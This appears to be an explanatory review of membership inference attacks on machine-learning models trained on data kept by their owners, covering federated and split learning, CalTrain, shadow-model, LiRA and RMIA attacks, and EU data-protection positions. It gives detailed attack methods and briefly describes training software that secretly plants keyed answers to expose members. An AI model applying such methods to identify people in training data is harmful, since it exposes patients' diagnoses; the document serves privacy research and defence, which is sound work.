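# Membership inference attacks and training data that stay with their owners

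## Membership inference and training on data that stay with their owners

A membership inference attack guesses whether a given record, called the candidate record, was in the training set of a machine-learning model. Records in the training set are members, and all others are non-members. The idea predates its use on neural networks, and *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) dates it back to "tracing" attacks on medical data sets. An auditor can also use the procedure to check whether a company erased someone's data after a deletion request, an application that *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists alongside the hostile ones.

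Two hospitals that treat the same infectious disease might want a model that predicts which patients will suffer a serious side effect from the standard drug. If neither may share its records with the other, they can train the model jointly while each keeps its own. Everyone in the training set has the disease, so anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the set also learns the diagnosis, even if nothing else in the record is revealed. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, use nearly the same case to explain why membership inference can be an immediate threat to privacy.

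Some designers of joint training systems hold that membership inference is ineffective when data and labels never leave their owner. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018), a paper mostly from IBM, argues that an attacker must already hold the candidate record, so one hospital cannot attack another hospital's records because it never sees them.

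The claim is disputed. Melis and colleagues showed that one participant could tell whether specific location records were in another participant's training data, although those data had never left their owner. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a red-team event in which four clients kept soybean genome records to themselves. The attacker played the coordinating server, colluded with one client, and could query every client's model. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes the winning entry for models trained without added noise. Conditions favoured the attacker. There were few samples, each with 125,767 gene variants, a combination that makes models likely to fit their training records too closely. The organisers also supplied the candidate records, which Gu and colleagues expect an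 attacker to lack.

Researchers also disagree about whether membership inference matters much in any setting. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that the attack is a real threat only when its precision is near-perfect and the data meet strict conditions, regardless of where the data are kept.

### Models, losses and overfitting

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes a patient's features (age, test results, other medication) and returns a probability for each possible answer. A record is one patient's features together with the label, which is the correct answer. In the hospital example, the label is whether the side effect occurred, not the disease, which all the members share.

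The loss measures how far the model's answer is from the label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so it is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 0.69 for 0.5. The gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training computes the gradient on a batch of records, moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats.

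A model overfits when it does much better on its training records than on other records of the same sort. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) measure overfitting as the average loss on fresh records minus the average loss on training records. Suppose the average loss is 0.6 on new patients and 0.1 on patients in the training set. A loss near 0.1 on a candidate record then suggests that the record was in the training set, and many attacks refine this test.

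### The attack as a game

Papers on the subject often define the attack as a game, a habit borrowed from cryptography. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, collected the variants in circulation. One of them, in terms of the hospitals, runs as follows:

1. Draw 399 records at random from the population of patients, then two more: the candidate and a substitute.
2. Toss a fair coin. On heads the candidate joins the 399, on tails the substitute does.
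3. Train the model on the resulting 400 records.
4. Give the attacker the candidate record and some output of the training, and ask which way the coin fell.

The candidate and the substitute come from the same population, so the candidate record alone gives no information about the coin flip. An attacker can therefore guess correctly with probability above one half only by using the output.

The contents of that output depend on the assumed threat. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs to the model and read the answers, as with a model behind a web service. The answers may be full probabilities or just the most likely label. With white-box access, the attacker also has the parameters, as when a model is installed on users' own devices. Grey-box access lies in between; for instance, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters. Joint training exposes further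 material that the terms "black-box" and "white-box" were not made to cover. Bai and colleagues point out that a participant or server can watch gradients and successive versions of the model during training.

In Carlini and colleagues' version of the game, the attacker also starts with the candidate record, its correct label, and the ability to draw further records from the same population. The attacker can use those further records to train shadow models, which are practice copies for learning how the target behaves on members and non-members. This game measures how much the output reveals to someone who already holds the record. It does not show how an outsider would obtain a record that a hospital has never shown to anyone, and much of the dispute is about that step.

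The measured risk also depends on how the candidate is chosen. Salem and colleagues distinguish a candidate drawn at random, which measures the risk to an average patient, from a fixed candidate, which measures the risk to one particular person. If the attacker can choose, the result is closer to a worst case, because the attacker would sensibly pick someone with a very unusual combination of test results, whom the model would probably get wrong unless it had trained on that record. The fair coin is also a simplification. A real attacker may think membership unlikely from the start, so some versions of the game use a biased coin.

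### Measuring success

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly calls members. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. The difference between the two is the attacker's advantage. With a fair coin, accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and of one minus the false-positive rate, which gives

advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate = 2 × accuracy − 1.

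Blind guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1.

Accuracy and advantage are averages, so they can hide the fact that an attack identifies a few people with certainty. Carlini and colleagues show this with two hypothetical attacks, which can be illustrated with 20,000 people, 10,000 of them members. Attack A classifies 10 members and 10 non-members with certainty and guesses at random, with even odds, for everyone else. On average it flags 5,005 members (those 10 and half of the other 9,990) and 4,995 non-members as members. Attack B does very slightly better than chance on everyone and flags the same number of each. Both attacks are right 50.05% of the time and have an advantage of 0.001.

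If each attacker makes a claim only when sure, Attack A identifies 10 people, all of them members. Attack B identifies nobody, because its guesses are equally uncertain for all 20,000. If the training set consists of patients with a stigmatised disease, Attack A has harmed 10 of them, even though its overall accuracy looks like random guessing.

The reverse has also happened with a real model. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and ran the simplest attack, which calls a record a member if its loss is low. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss. It was far better at recognising non-members, with no mistakes among the 1% of images with the highest loss. With the threshold set to mislabel only 0.1% of non-members as members, it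 identified no members.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Attack A has a true-positive rate of 0.1% with no false positives. Salem and colleagues still prefer advantage for their own purposes because it is easy to interpret and connects directly to the guarantees of differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can change what an observer sees. Carlini and colleagues' measure is more useful for a question like "could this model expose some of our patients?"

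### Four ways of keeping the contents secret

In-silo data are data whose contents the owner never discloses outside its organisation or device. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) includes the same condition in its definition of collaborative learning, in which the parties keep their local data private and exchange updates instead. Owners must still share something to train a joint model, and arrangements differ considerably in what is shared and who can see it.

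The best-known way to train a model on data that stay with their owners is federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced it at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. A server sends the current model to the owners. Each owner trains it on its own records and sends back an update, either gradients or new parameters. The server then averages the updates, weighting each by the number of records used to produce it.

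Here is one round with the two hospitals. Let the model have a single parameter, currently 0.50, and let the step size be 0.1. Hospital A has 300 records and finds an average gradient of −0.80, so it moves the parameter up to 0.58. Hospital B has 100 records and a gradient of +0.40, so it moves down to 0.46. The server computes

(300/400) × 0.58 + (100/400) × 0.46 = 0.435 + 0.115 = 0.55

and sends 0.55 to both hospitals for the next round. A real model has many parameters, and each hospital would usually take many steps before reporting, but the averaging is the same for every parameter.

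The server in this round sees 0.58 and 0.46 separately, while Hospital B receives only the average. But Hospital B knows its own contribution, so if it also knows the record counts, it can subtract 0.115 from 0.55, divide by three quarters, and recover Hospital A's 0.58. With dozens of hospitals, it could recover only the combined contribution of the others. McMahan and colleagues wrote that the strength of the privacy benefit depends on what the updates contain. The benefit is slight in one of their examples, where a phone computes a gradient for a model whose features are the words a person typed, because the non-zero entries reveal those words.

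Vertical federated learning is for owners who hold different facts about the same people. *A Study of Secure Algorithms for Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) gives the example of a bank that holds financial features and a hospital that holds health data and the labels. Yu, Han and colleagues describe the procedure in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024). The parties first run a matching protocol to find the people they have in common. For each of these people, the bank runs its features through its part of the model and sends the intermediate output to the hospital. The hospital combines this output with its own data, computes the loss against the label, and returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the bank's output. Both parties then update their parameters and move on to the next batch.

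*LEA* (2026) presents an attack that infers labels, despite what it reports as a common belief that exchanging only intermediate values keeps features and labels safe. Yu and colleagues consider the vertical arrangement generally more exposed than the ordinary federated one, because each message concerns one identifiable person instead of summarising many records. Membership is revealed more simply, because the parties have to know who is in the overlap in order to train, and the matching protocol hides only the people outside it. If the hospital's files cover only patients with the disease, the bank can read the diagnosis off the list of matched customers without an attack.

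Split learning divides a network in two. A hospital runs the first layers on its own machines and sends their output to a server, which runs the remaining layers and returns the gradient at the cut. In the basic version, the hospital must also send the server the labels. In *Split learning for health* (2018), Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues proposed several configurations for medical institutions, including one that does not share labels. Even then, the labels may leak. *LightSplit* (2026) notes that gradients at the cut can reveal them, and *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes attacks that infer them by grouping similar intermediate outputs. These attacks recover labels rather than establish membership.

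CalTrain, a system by Gu and colleagues, lets the records leave the hospitals in encrypted form. It relies on a secure enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields even from the machine's operating system. Each hospital first verifies that the enclave is genuine and runs the agreed code. It then sends the enclave a decryption key and uploads its encrypted records, which can be read only inside the enclave. Enclave memory was small at the time (128 megabytes), so only the first layers of the network run there. The remaining layers run outside, on intermediate outputs that the server's operator could inspect. Gu and colleagues tested how much those outputs still resembled the original images. In their 18-layer network, the outputs of the first three layers revealed too much, so they advise running the first four inside the enclave.

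CalTrain does not give labels the same protection. Participants release them along with the encrypted records, so labels do not stay with their owner even in the system whose designers made the disputed argument. CalTrain also stores a "fingerprint" of every training record, a list of numbers taken from near the end of the network, so that investigators can later trace a bad prediction to the hospital that supplied the data.

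| Arrangement | What leaves the owner | What the server sees | What a fellow participant sees | What a user of the finished model sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Updates, every round | Each owner's update | The averaged model, every round | Predictions, or the whole model |
| Vertical federated learning | Identities of shared people; intermediate outputs or gradients for each of them | The same messages, if a separate server coordinates | The list of shared people and the messages sent to it | Predictions that the parties compute together |
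| Split learning | Intermediate outputs for each record; labels, in the plain version | Those outputs, and any labels sent | No raw data or model details, in the design of Vepakomma and colleagues | Predictions, or the whole model if the owners release it |
| Training in an enclave (CalTrain) | Encrypted records and readable labels | Labels, intermediate outputs, later layers of the model, fingerprints | The finished model | Predictions, or the whole model for participants |

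The last column needs a different defence from the others. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a post from a British government body working with NIST, separates attacks on the updates during training from attacks on the finished model, and says they need different defences. Cryptography can hide the 0.58 and the 0.46 from the server, but it does not protect the 0.55, which the hospitals set out to produce and will give to every doctor who uses the model. Gu and colleagues accept that participants in their own system receive the trained model at the end and can both query it and inspect its parameters, so their case depends entirely on the missing candidate record.

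## The view that a trained model reveals its members wherever it was trained

Most published work on membership inference locates the leak in the trained model's behaviour. The attacker needs the candidate record, the model's output for it, and an estimate of what that output would have been if the record had not been in the training set. Where the owner stores the data does not affect this calculation, but Gu and colleagues argue that it may determine whether an attacker can obtain the candidate record at all.

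The two hospitals' round of federated training, which ended at a parameter of 0.55, makes the argument concrete. If the hospitals had put all 400 records in one building, the average gradient would have been

(300 × −0.80 + 100 × 0.40) / 400 = −0.50

and a step of size 0.1 from 0.50 would also have ended at 0.55. The two procedures give the same model, so they expose the members equally to anyone who queries it. The match is exact only if each hospital takes a single step per round. With many local steps the two models drift apart, and then someone has to measure how much each reveals. The best-known attack experiments used models trained on data in one place, so they support the view for federated models through this argument and not by direct test.

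### A person's DNA in a pooled sample

The oldest evidence comes from genetics. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) studied whether a forensic laboratory could find one person's DNA in a mixture of many people's DNA. They used positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. Each person carries two copies of the genome, so one person's frequency of a given letter at a position is 0, 0.5 or 1. A mixture of many people's DNA has a frequency in between.

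For each position, Homer and colleagues compared the person's frequency Y with the frequency M in the mixture and the frequency Pop in a reference population of similar ancestry:

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

D is positive when the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. Suppose 100 people contribute equally to a mixture, the reference frequency at one position is 0.30, and the person in question has two copies of the letter, so Y is 1. If the other 99 people match the reference, this person's presence raises the mixture's frequency from 0.30 to 0.307, and D is 0.70 − 0.693 = 0.007. At a single position, sampling accidents and measurement noise easily swamp so small a shift. The test therefore adds up the evidence over all s positions:

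T = (average of D) × √s / (standard deviation of D)

If D averages 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.03 over 50,000 positions, T is about 22. T should be near 0 for someone not in the mixture, and values above about 4 would be very rare.

Homer and colleagues tried this on eight laboratory-made mixtures. In every mixture of more than 40 people, they identified everyone present, with no false positives. In two of the mixtures, each person they were looking for had contributed only about 0.15% to 0.25% of the DNA. In simulations, the method could still find one person among 1,000. The two-person mixtures produced false positives because parents and children of a contributor also tested positive. Homer and colleagues point out that the method can therefore detect a person from the genotype of their mother or father. An attacker does not always need the exact candidate record, at least when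 relatives have similar records.

All of these tests used physical or simulated mixtures, and the paper's discussion extends the result to medical privacy by argument. Studies that look for the genetic causes of a disease often published the frequency of each DNA letter among their patients, partly to mask the individuals. A table of frequencies is arithmetically the same as a mixture, so someone with a patient's genotype could run the same test on the table and learn that the patient was in the disease group, even though the study had released no individual record. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded in the same month by removing pooled frequencies from its public websites and offering them only to researchers who applied for access. The restriction had drawbacks. Dienekes (2008), a blogger on human genetics, asked who would decide which scientists were respectable enough,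 and noted that a public ancestry calculator could not have existed without open frequency data.

The method was also less reliable outside the laboratory. It needs a reference population whose ancestry closely matches that of the mixture. Without one, it is hard to set a threshold, so false-positive rates in practice were considerably higher than people first believed.

### Shadow models and the Texas hospital records

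A neural network publishes no frequencies, and an attacker has no formula for how one record changes its answers. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, got round this by training copies and watching what happened. Their attack needs only black-box access:

1. The attacker gathers records that resemble the target's training data and trains several shadow models on them, with the same algorithm or the same commercial service as the target.
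2. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and marks the answers "in", then queries it with as many fresh records and marks those answers "out".
3. For each possible label, the attacker trains a small classifier to tell "in" answers from "out" answers.
4. The attacker queries the target with the candidate record and runs the answer through the classifier for that record's label.

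Shokri and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes complete step 1 without any data from the hospitals, by generating the records. Starting from a random record, the attacker changes a few features at a time and keeps a change only if it raises the target model's confidence in a chosen label. Once the confidence is high enough, the attacker adds the record to the shadow models' training data. Against a model of shopping habits trained by Google's commercial service, the attack was right 94% of the time when the shadow models were trained on real shoppers' records and 90% of the time when they were trained on generated ones. Shokri and colleagues expect the method to fail for high-resolution images, because a random search is unlikely to find one that the model classifies with high confidence.

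Shokri and colleagues' medical experiment used discharge records that the state of Texas had published for 2006 to 2009. The task was to predict a patient's main procedure, out of the 100 most frequent, from facts such as the diagnosis, the cause of injury and the patient's age. The data set had 67,330 records with 6,170 yes-or-no features each. The researchers gave 10,000 of these records to Google's service, which returned a model that was right on 66% of its training records and 51% of others. They then attacked the model with ten shadow models and measured precision, the share of the records called members that really were members. Half the test records were members, so blind guessing would have a precision of 0.5. The attack's precision was above 0.6 for most procedures, above 0.7 for half of them, and above 0.85 for more than 20.

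These numbers established the field, but they are averages over all of an attacker's claims. Carlini and colleagues re-ran the shadow-model attack on better-trained image classifiers, holding the attack's false-positive rate to 0.1%. It found 0.3% of the members of a CIFAR-10 model and 1.6% of the members of a model trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 kinds of object instead of ten. The researchers also consider the Texas and shopping data sets too simple to be good privacy benchmarks.

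### Loss and the generalisation gap

An attacker can do nearly as well on average without any shadow models. Yeom and colleagues analysed an attacker who looks only at the loss, and they proved exactly how that attacker's success depends on overfitting. The proof assumes that the loss can never exceed some number B. The attacker calls the candidate a non-member with probability loss/B, and otherwise a member. Members then get the verdict "non-member" at a rate equal to their average loss divided by B, and the same holds for fresh records, so the attacker's advantage is the difference:

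advantage = (average loss on fresh records − average loss on training records) / B

The part in brackets, their measure of overfitting, is also called the generalisation gap.

For the Texas model, suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that B is 1. The attack then labels a record a member whenever the model gets it right. It correctly identifies 66% of members and mislabels 51% of non-members, which gives an advantage of 0.15 and an accuracy of 57.5%. Shokri and colleagues reported over 70% accuracy on this data set, so the model's full probabilities must carry membership information beyond whether the answer was right.

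Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the formula does not apply to it directly, and an attacker would more naturally set a threshold on the loss. Yeom and colleagues worked out a threshold attack for models that predict a quantity, such as a drug dose, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. If errors on new patients are spread twice as widely as errors on training patients, the best rule is to call a patient a member when the size of the error is below about 1.36 times the training spread. This rule labels 83% of members and 50% of non-members as members, an advantage of about 0.32. An attacker often need not estimate the spread, because developers publish standard errors along with their models.

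Overfitting is therefore enough to expose members, but Yeom and colleagues also proved that it is not required. They described a training program that secretly uses a key to derive a second input from each training record and trains the model to give a planted answer to it. Someone with the key can test any candidate record by computing its second input and checking for the planted answer. The attacker's advantage is close to 1, even though the model behaves almost exactly as it should on ordinary patients and overfits hardly more than a model trained without this step. Yeom and colleagues trained image networks this way and lost very little accuracy. Hospitals that keep every record in-house but train with somebody else's closed software would be vulnerable to this attack.

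### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single loss threshold applies the same standard to every patient. But the model may get a textbook case right whether or not it trained on that patient, and it may still do poorly on an unusual case that it trained on many times. Carlini and colleagues' Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) sets a separate standard for each patient.

The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples, half of them with the candidate and half without. Each shadow model gives some probability p to the candidate's correct label. The attacker converts p into log-odds,

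φ = log(p / (1 − p))

because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, while their log-odds roughly follow a bell curve. The "in" models give one bell curve, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and the "out" models give another. The attacker then queries the target once and compares the heights of the two curves at the target's log-odds:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

Here N is the height of the bell curve with the given mean and variance. A large Λ suggests membership, and the attacker sets the threshold according to how many false positives are tolerable. The Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that if the attacker knew the two distributions exactly, no other test on the same number could find more members at the same false-positive rate.

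Take a patient whose log-odds average 6 when the record is in the training set and 3 when it is out, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The target model returns 5.5. That is 0.5 standard deviations from the "in" mean and 2.5 from the "out" mean, so

Λ = exp(−0.5²/2) / exp(−2.5²/2) = exp(3) ≈ 20.

The model's answer is 20 times as likely if the patient was a member as if they were not. An attacker who started with even odds would now be 95% sure that the patient was in the study, while one who started at 1% would be only 17% sure. The model gave the correct label a probability of 99.6%, and would typically have given it 95.3% if trained without this patient. No doctor using the model would notice the difference.

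A second patient has a very common profile, with log-odds that average 6 in models trained on the record and 5.5 in models that weren't. The target model again returns 5.5, so the loss is the same as for the first patient, but the likelihood ratio is about 0.9, which is slight evidence against membership. The plain loss attack finds so few members with confidence because its lowest losses belong largely to easy records like this one.

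For their main results, Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models, or 64 for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. They trained each model on a random half of the data, so they could reuse the same 256 models for every candidate. A CIFAR model took six minutes to train, so training all 256 one after another would take about 26 hours.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10, 27.6% on CIFAR-100, and 1.4% for a small language model trained on Wikipedia text. The CIFAR-10 test used 25,000 members and as many non-members, so an attacker would correctly identify 2,100 members and misidentify 25 non-members. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA still found 2.2% of members on CIFAR-10 and 11.2% on CIFAR-100. The best earlier attacks found 2.2% and 7.4% at the higher rate of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues added the parts of the attack one at a time on CIFAR-10.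 Setting a threshold for each candidate raised the true-positive rate from 0 to 1.7%, using log-odds and bell curves raised it to 5.6%, and querying with shifted and mirrored copies of the image raised it to 8.4%.

The main experiments gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage because the shadow models drew on the same pool of images as the target, so their training sets overlapped with the target's. On another data set, Carlini and colleagues found that the attack worked just as well when the shadow data shared no records with the target's. It found fewer members when the shadow images came from a different source. When the attacker guessed the wrong network design, the true-positive rate against one widely used type of network fell only from 5% to 4%. An attacker targeting the hospitals could therefore train the shadow models on patients from elsewhere, as long as those patients were similar.

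### Getting by with fewer shadow models

Half of LiRA's shadow models have to train on the candidate, so an attacker must train new shadow models for each new candidate. Carlini and colleagues also describe an offline version that uses only "out" models, which can be trained in advance. It measures how unlikely the target's answer would be for a non-member. In the example above, a non-member would reach 5.5 or more about 0.6% of the time. They reported that the offline version loses at most a fifth of the true-positive rate. But when Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the published code on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the offline version found 1.37% of members and the full version found 3.39%.

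Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed RMIA (robust membership inference attack), which needs less computation because it extracts more information from each shadow model by also using ordinary records from the population. The attacker divides the probability that the target gives to the candidate's correct label by the average probability that the shadow models give to it. The attacker then does the same for many population records that were not in the training set. The candidate's score is the share of those records whose ratio is lower than the candidate's, by a set margin if the attacker requires one.

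Suppose the target model gives the candidate's label a probability of 0.96 and the shadow models give it an average of 0.64. The ratio is 1.5. (With "out" models only, RMIA first scales the average up to allow for the effect of training on the record.) If the candidate's ratio is higher than those of 990 out of 1,000 population records, its score is 0.99. With no extra margin, classifying every record that scores at least 0.99 as a member should give a false-positive rate of about 1%, so the attacker knows roughly how many false positives to expect.

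Zarifzadeh and colleagues measured the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, averaged over ten target models. Where they tested both the offline and full versions of LiRA, the table lists the better result.

| Shadow models | LiRA, CIFAR-10 | RMIA, CIFAR-10 | LiRA, CIFAR-100 | RMIA, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48% | 1.19% | 0.54% | 2.06% |
| 2 | 0.76% | 1.71% | 1.52% | 4.90% |
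| 4 | 1.38% | 2.91% | 3.64% | 7.05% |
| 254 | 3.39% | 4.31% | 10.85% | 11.35% |

With hundreds of shadow models, RMIA and LiRA perform similarly, and on CIFAR-100 the gap between them is smaller than the variation between target models. RMIA's main advantage is with few shadow models. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* criticizes LiRA for falling to nearly random guessing with two shadow models, a practical number to train. RMIA partly addresses this weakness. With four models it finds more members than LiRA does, though its rates are still below 10%. On ImageNet, whose training set is 20 times larger, RMIA with four models found 0.45% of members and LiRA found 0.01%.

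The ranking of attacks remains unsettled. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) says LiRA is still widely regarded as the strongest black-box attack at very low false-positive rates. It also reports that black-box attacks do nearly as well as those that use the model's parameters, because the final loss on a record is the best single indicator of its membership. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) compared LiRA and RMIA on networks adapted from an earlier task and found that neither was best in every case.

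*Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) looked at attackers whose data contain no examples of the candidate's class. An attacker would be in this position if, for example, one hospital had all the patients with a rare condition. RMIA often did worse than LiRA in this setting, because the target's confidence on the unfamiliar class looked exaggerated compared with the population records, and too many non-members were mistaken for members. The paper's own attack trains a model on non-members to predict, for each record, a score that very few similar non-members would exceed. It then flags candidates that exceed their predicted score. The paper's version requires the candidate's features but not its true label, which weakens any defence that relies on keeping only the label secret.

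### What strengthens and weakens the signal

Overfitting is the most commonly named cause of membership leakage, and experiments generally support this. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack* reports that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss, so a developer can estimate the risk without running an attack. The more familiar gap between training and test accuracy is a poorer guide. Carlini and colleagues found two CIFAR-10 models with identical accuracy gaps, one of which was 100 times more vulnerable than the other. A model's loss on members can keep falling long after it classifies all of them correctly, and accuracy does not measure that change.

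Membership inference works better on models trained on small datasets, since each record then has more influence on the model. When Shokri and colleagues increased the training set of their CIFAR-10 model from 2,500 images to 15,000, the attack's median precision fell from 0.78 to 0.71. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns that models trained on small patient groups often memorise heavily, though it cites earlier work for this rather than measuring it.

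Having many features has a similar effect. In Homer and colleagues' test, each position in the genome adds a little evidence, and T grows with the square root of the number of positions. A neural network with thousands of features per patient can fit each patient individually using some combination of those features. The soybean models in the 2025 NIST exercise were vulnerable for both reasons.

Repeated passes over the data also matter, because each pass lowers the model's loss on the same records a little further. Shokri and colleagues had Amazon's service train two models on the same 10,000 shoppers. The attack's median precision was 0.74 with up to ten passes and 0.84 with up to 100. The second model also had a stronger setting against overfitting, which should have lowered the precision, so the extra passes probably explain the rise. Developers of large language models often train on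 most of their text only once or a few times, which may be one reason membership attacks on these models have mostly done poorly.

Risk also varies widely within a single training set. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 and measured the distance between the "in" and "out" bell curves for each image. The curves nearly coincided for ordinary CIFAR-10 images and were somewhat further apart for correctly labelled images from another collection. They were much further apart for deliberately mislabelled images, because a model gives a wrong label high probability only if it has memorised that example. In a hospital, this would expose patients whose outcomes were entered wrongly as well as those with unusual test results.

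Developers can reduce the signal by using more records, making fewer training passes, or training on randomly altered copies of each record. Carlini and colleagues found that altered copies made image models harder to attack, but none of these measures removed the signal. The CIFAR-10 model on which LiRA found 8.4% of members already used altered copies, early stopping and a penalty on large parameters, and it was right on 92% of new images. Among the models they compared, larger and more accurate ones were generally easier to attack. They cite theoretical work by Feldman suggesting that a model may have to memorise some rare cases to predict new ones as well as possible. If so, a hospital that wants good predictions for unusual patients will have to accept some exposure of the unusual patients it trained on.

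A model can reveal membership without harming anyone. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) tested a model trained on patients' medical histories by giving it part of a history and reading the probabilities it assigned to what came next. The paper accepts that such outputs can leak membership even if the developer never releases the model. But it stresses that the attacker must already know a good deal about the patient, and argues that detecting membership is not by itself a privacy risk, especially when the training records had no names. By its standard, a model fails if the prompt that reveals membership also identifies one individual, for instance through a unique diagnosis.

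### Whether the law treats a model as anonymous

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data, so it covers a trained model only if the model contains such data. The hospitals can share their model freely if it is anonymous. Otherwise, sending it to another clinic transfers patient data, even though the records themselves never left the hospitals.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, stated its position in December 2024 in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. Varytimidou's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* quotes it as saying that models trained with personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". In context, this means that some of these models can be considered anonymous and others can't, and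 that regulators must decide case by case.

Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* explains that a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it, taking account of methods such as membership inference, is insignificant and queries to it do not yield personal data. In slides for a webinar, the EDPB (2025) listed what an authority could examine when a developer claims anonymity: how the developer chose and prepared the data, how the training worked, what audits found, and how well the model resisted attacks, including membership inference. Much like the attack researchers, European regulators thus focus on the model itself. A developer who wants to call a model anonymous has to produce evidence about the model, and showing where the training records stayed would not be enough.

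The opinion refers to likelihood but sets no rate. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) argues that the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate fits the legal standard well, since the GDPR is concerned with means that someone is "reasonably likely" to use to single a person out. It interprets recent guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office the same way. This doesn't settle what rate would be too high. LiRA's 8.4% on CIFAR-10 would be hard to call insignificant, but a lawyer could argue either side about RMIA's 0.45% on ImageNet.

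In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which define data as anonymous if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. The draft was open for public comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft follows a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice in taking a "relative" approach. The same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do.

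If this reasoning applied to trained models, a model holder's lack of a candidate record would carry some legal weight. A software company that has never seen a patient file could perhaps treat the hospitals' model as anonymous. A nearby clinic that had treated some of the same patients might have to treat the same model as personal data, because it would already hold much of what an attacker needs.

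## The view that the attack fails when records and labels stay with their owner

Every attack described so far starts from a candidate record, such as a DNA sample or a patient's file. Gu and colleagues base their case against membership inference on this requirement and conclude that the attack best suits public data sets. If a developer trains a model on part of ImageNet, anyone with a copy of the whole collection can test which pictures the developer used. In CalTrain, hospitals cannot read one another's records, so they have no candidate records to test.

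The premise is correct, since the basic attack Shokri and colleagues defined starts from a known record. But Gu and colleagues accept that CalTrain's participants can query the finished model, and they add that training with differential privacy would limit the attack's success. That precaution would be unnecessary if no attacker could ever hold a candidate record. Their experiments measured accuracy, speed, leakage from intermediate outputs and the tracing of poisoned data, but did not include a membership inference attack, so the argument rests on reasoning alone.

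This reasoning overlooks that a hospital that cannot read another hospital's files may still have a copy of a record from somewhere else. CalTrain keeps fingerprints for tracing wrong predictions, and these might make such a copy easy to check. Someone with the copy could run it through the model and ask the tracing service for the closest matches to the resulting fingerprint. If the service showed how close each match was, a distance of zero would strongly suggest that the record was in the training set, and the stored source would point to the hospital that supplied it.

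### Narrower claims since CalTrain

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) makes the closest recent claim and supports it with measurements. It describes VEIL, a system from the company Integrated Quantum Technologies. The data's owner runs an encoder, a network that compresses each record into a short list of numbers, and exports only those numbers. In one demonstration, an image of 784 pixels became two numbers. Samuelson attacked models trained on such lists and found no statistically significant membership leakage, even when the attacker had label information. With the same label information, Samuelson found significant leakage in two of the comparison systems, both of which used differential privacy.

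Samuelson explicitly avoids claiming that the attack is impossible. The result assumes an attacker who lacks the raw records and the training logs and cannot query the encoder. Samuelson treats an encoder open to queries as a separate threat. That exception could matter for the two hospitals. If they shared an encoder, staff at each would have to run new patients' records through it to get predictions, and they could run a candidate record through it the same way.

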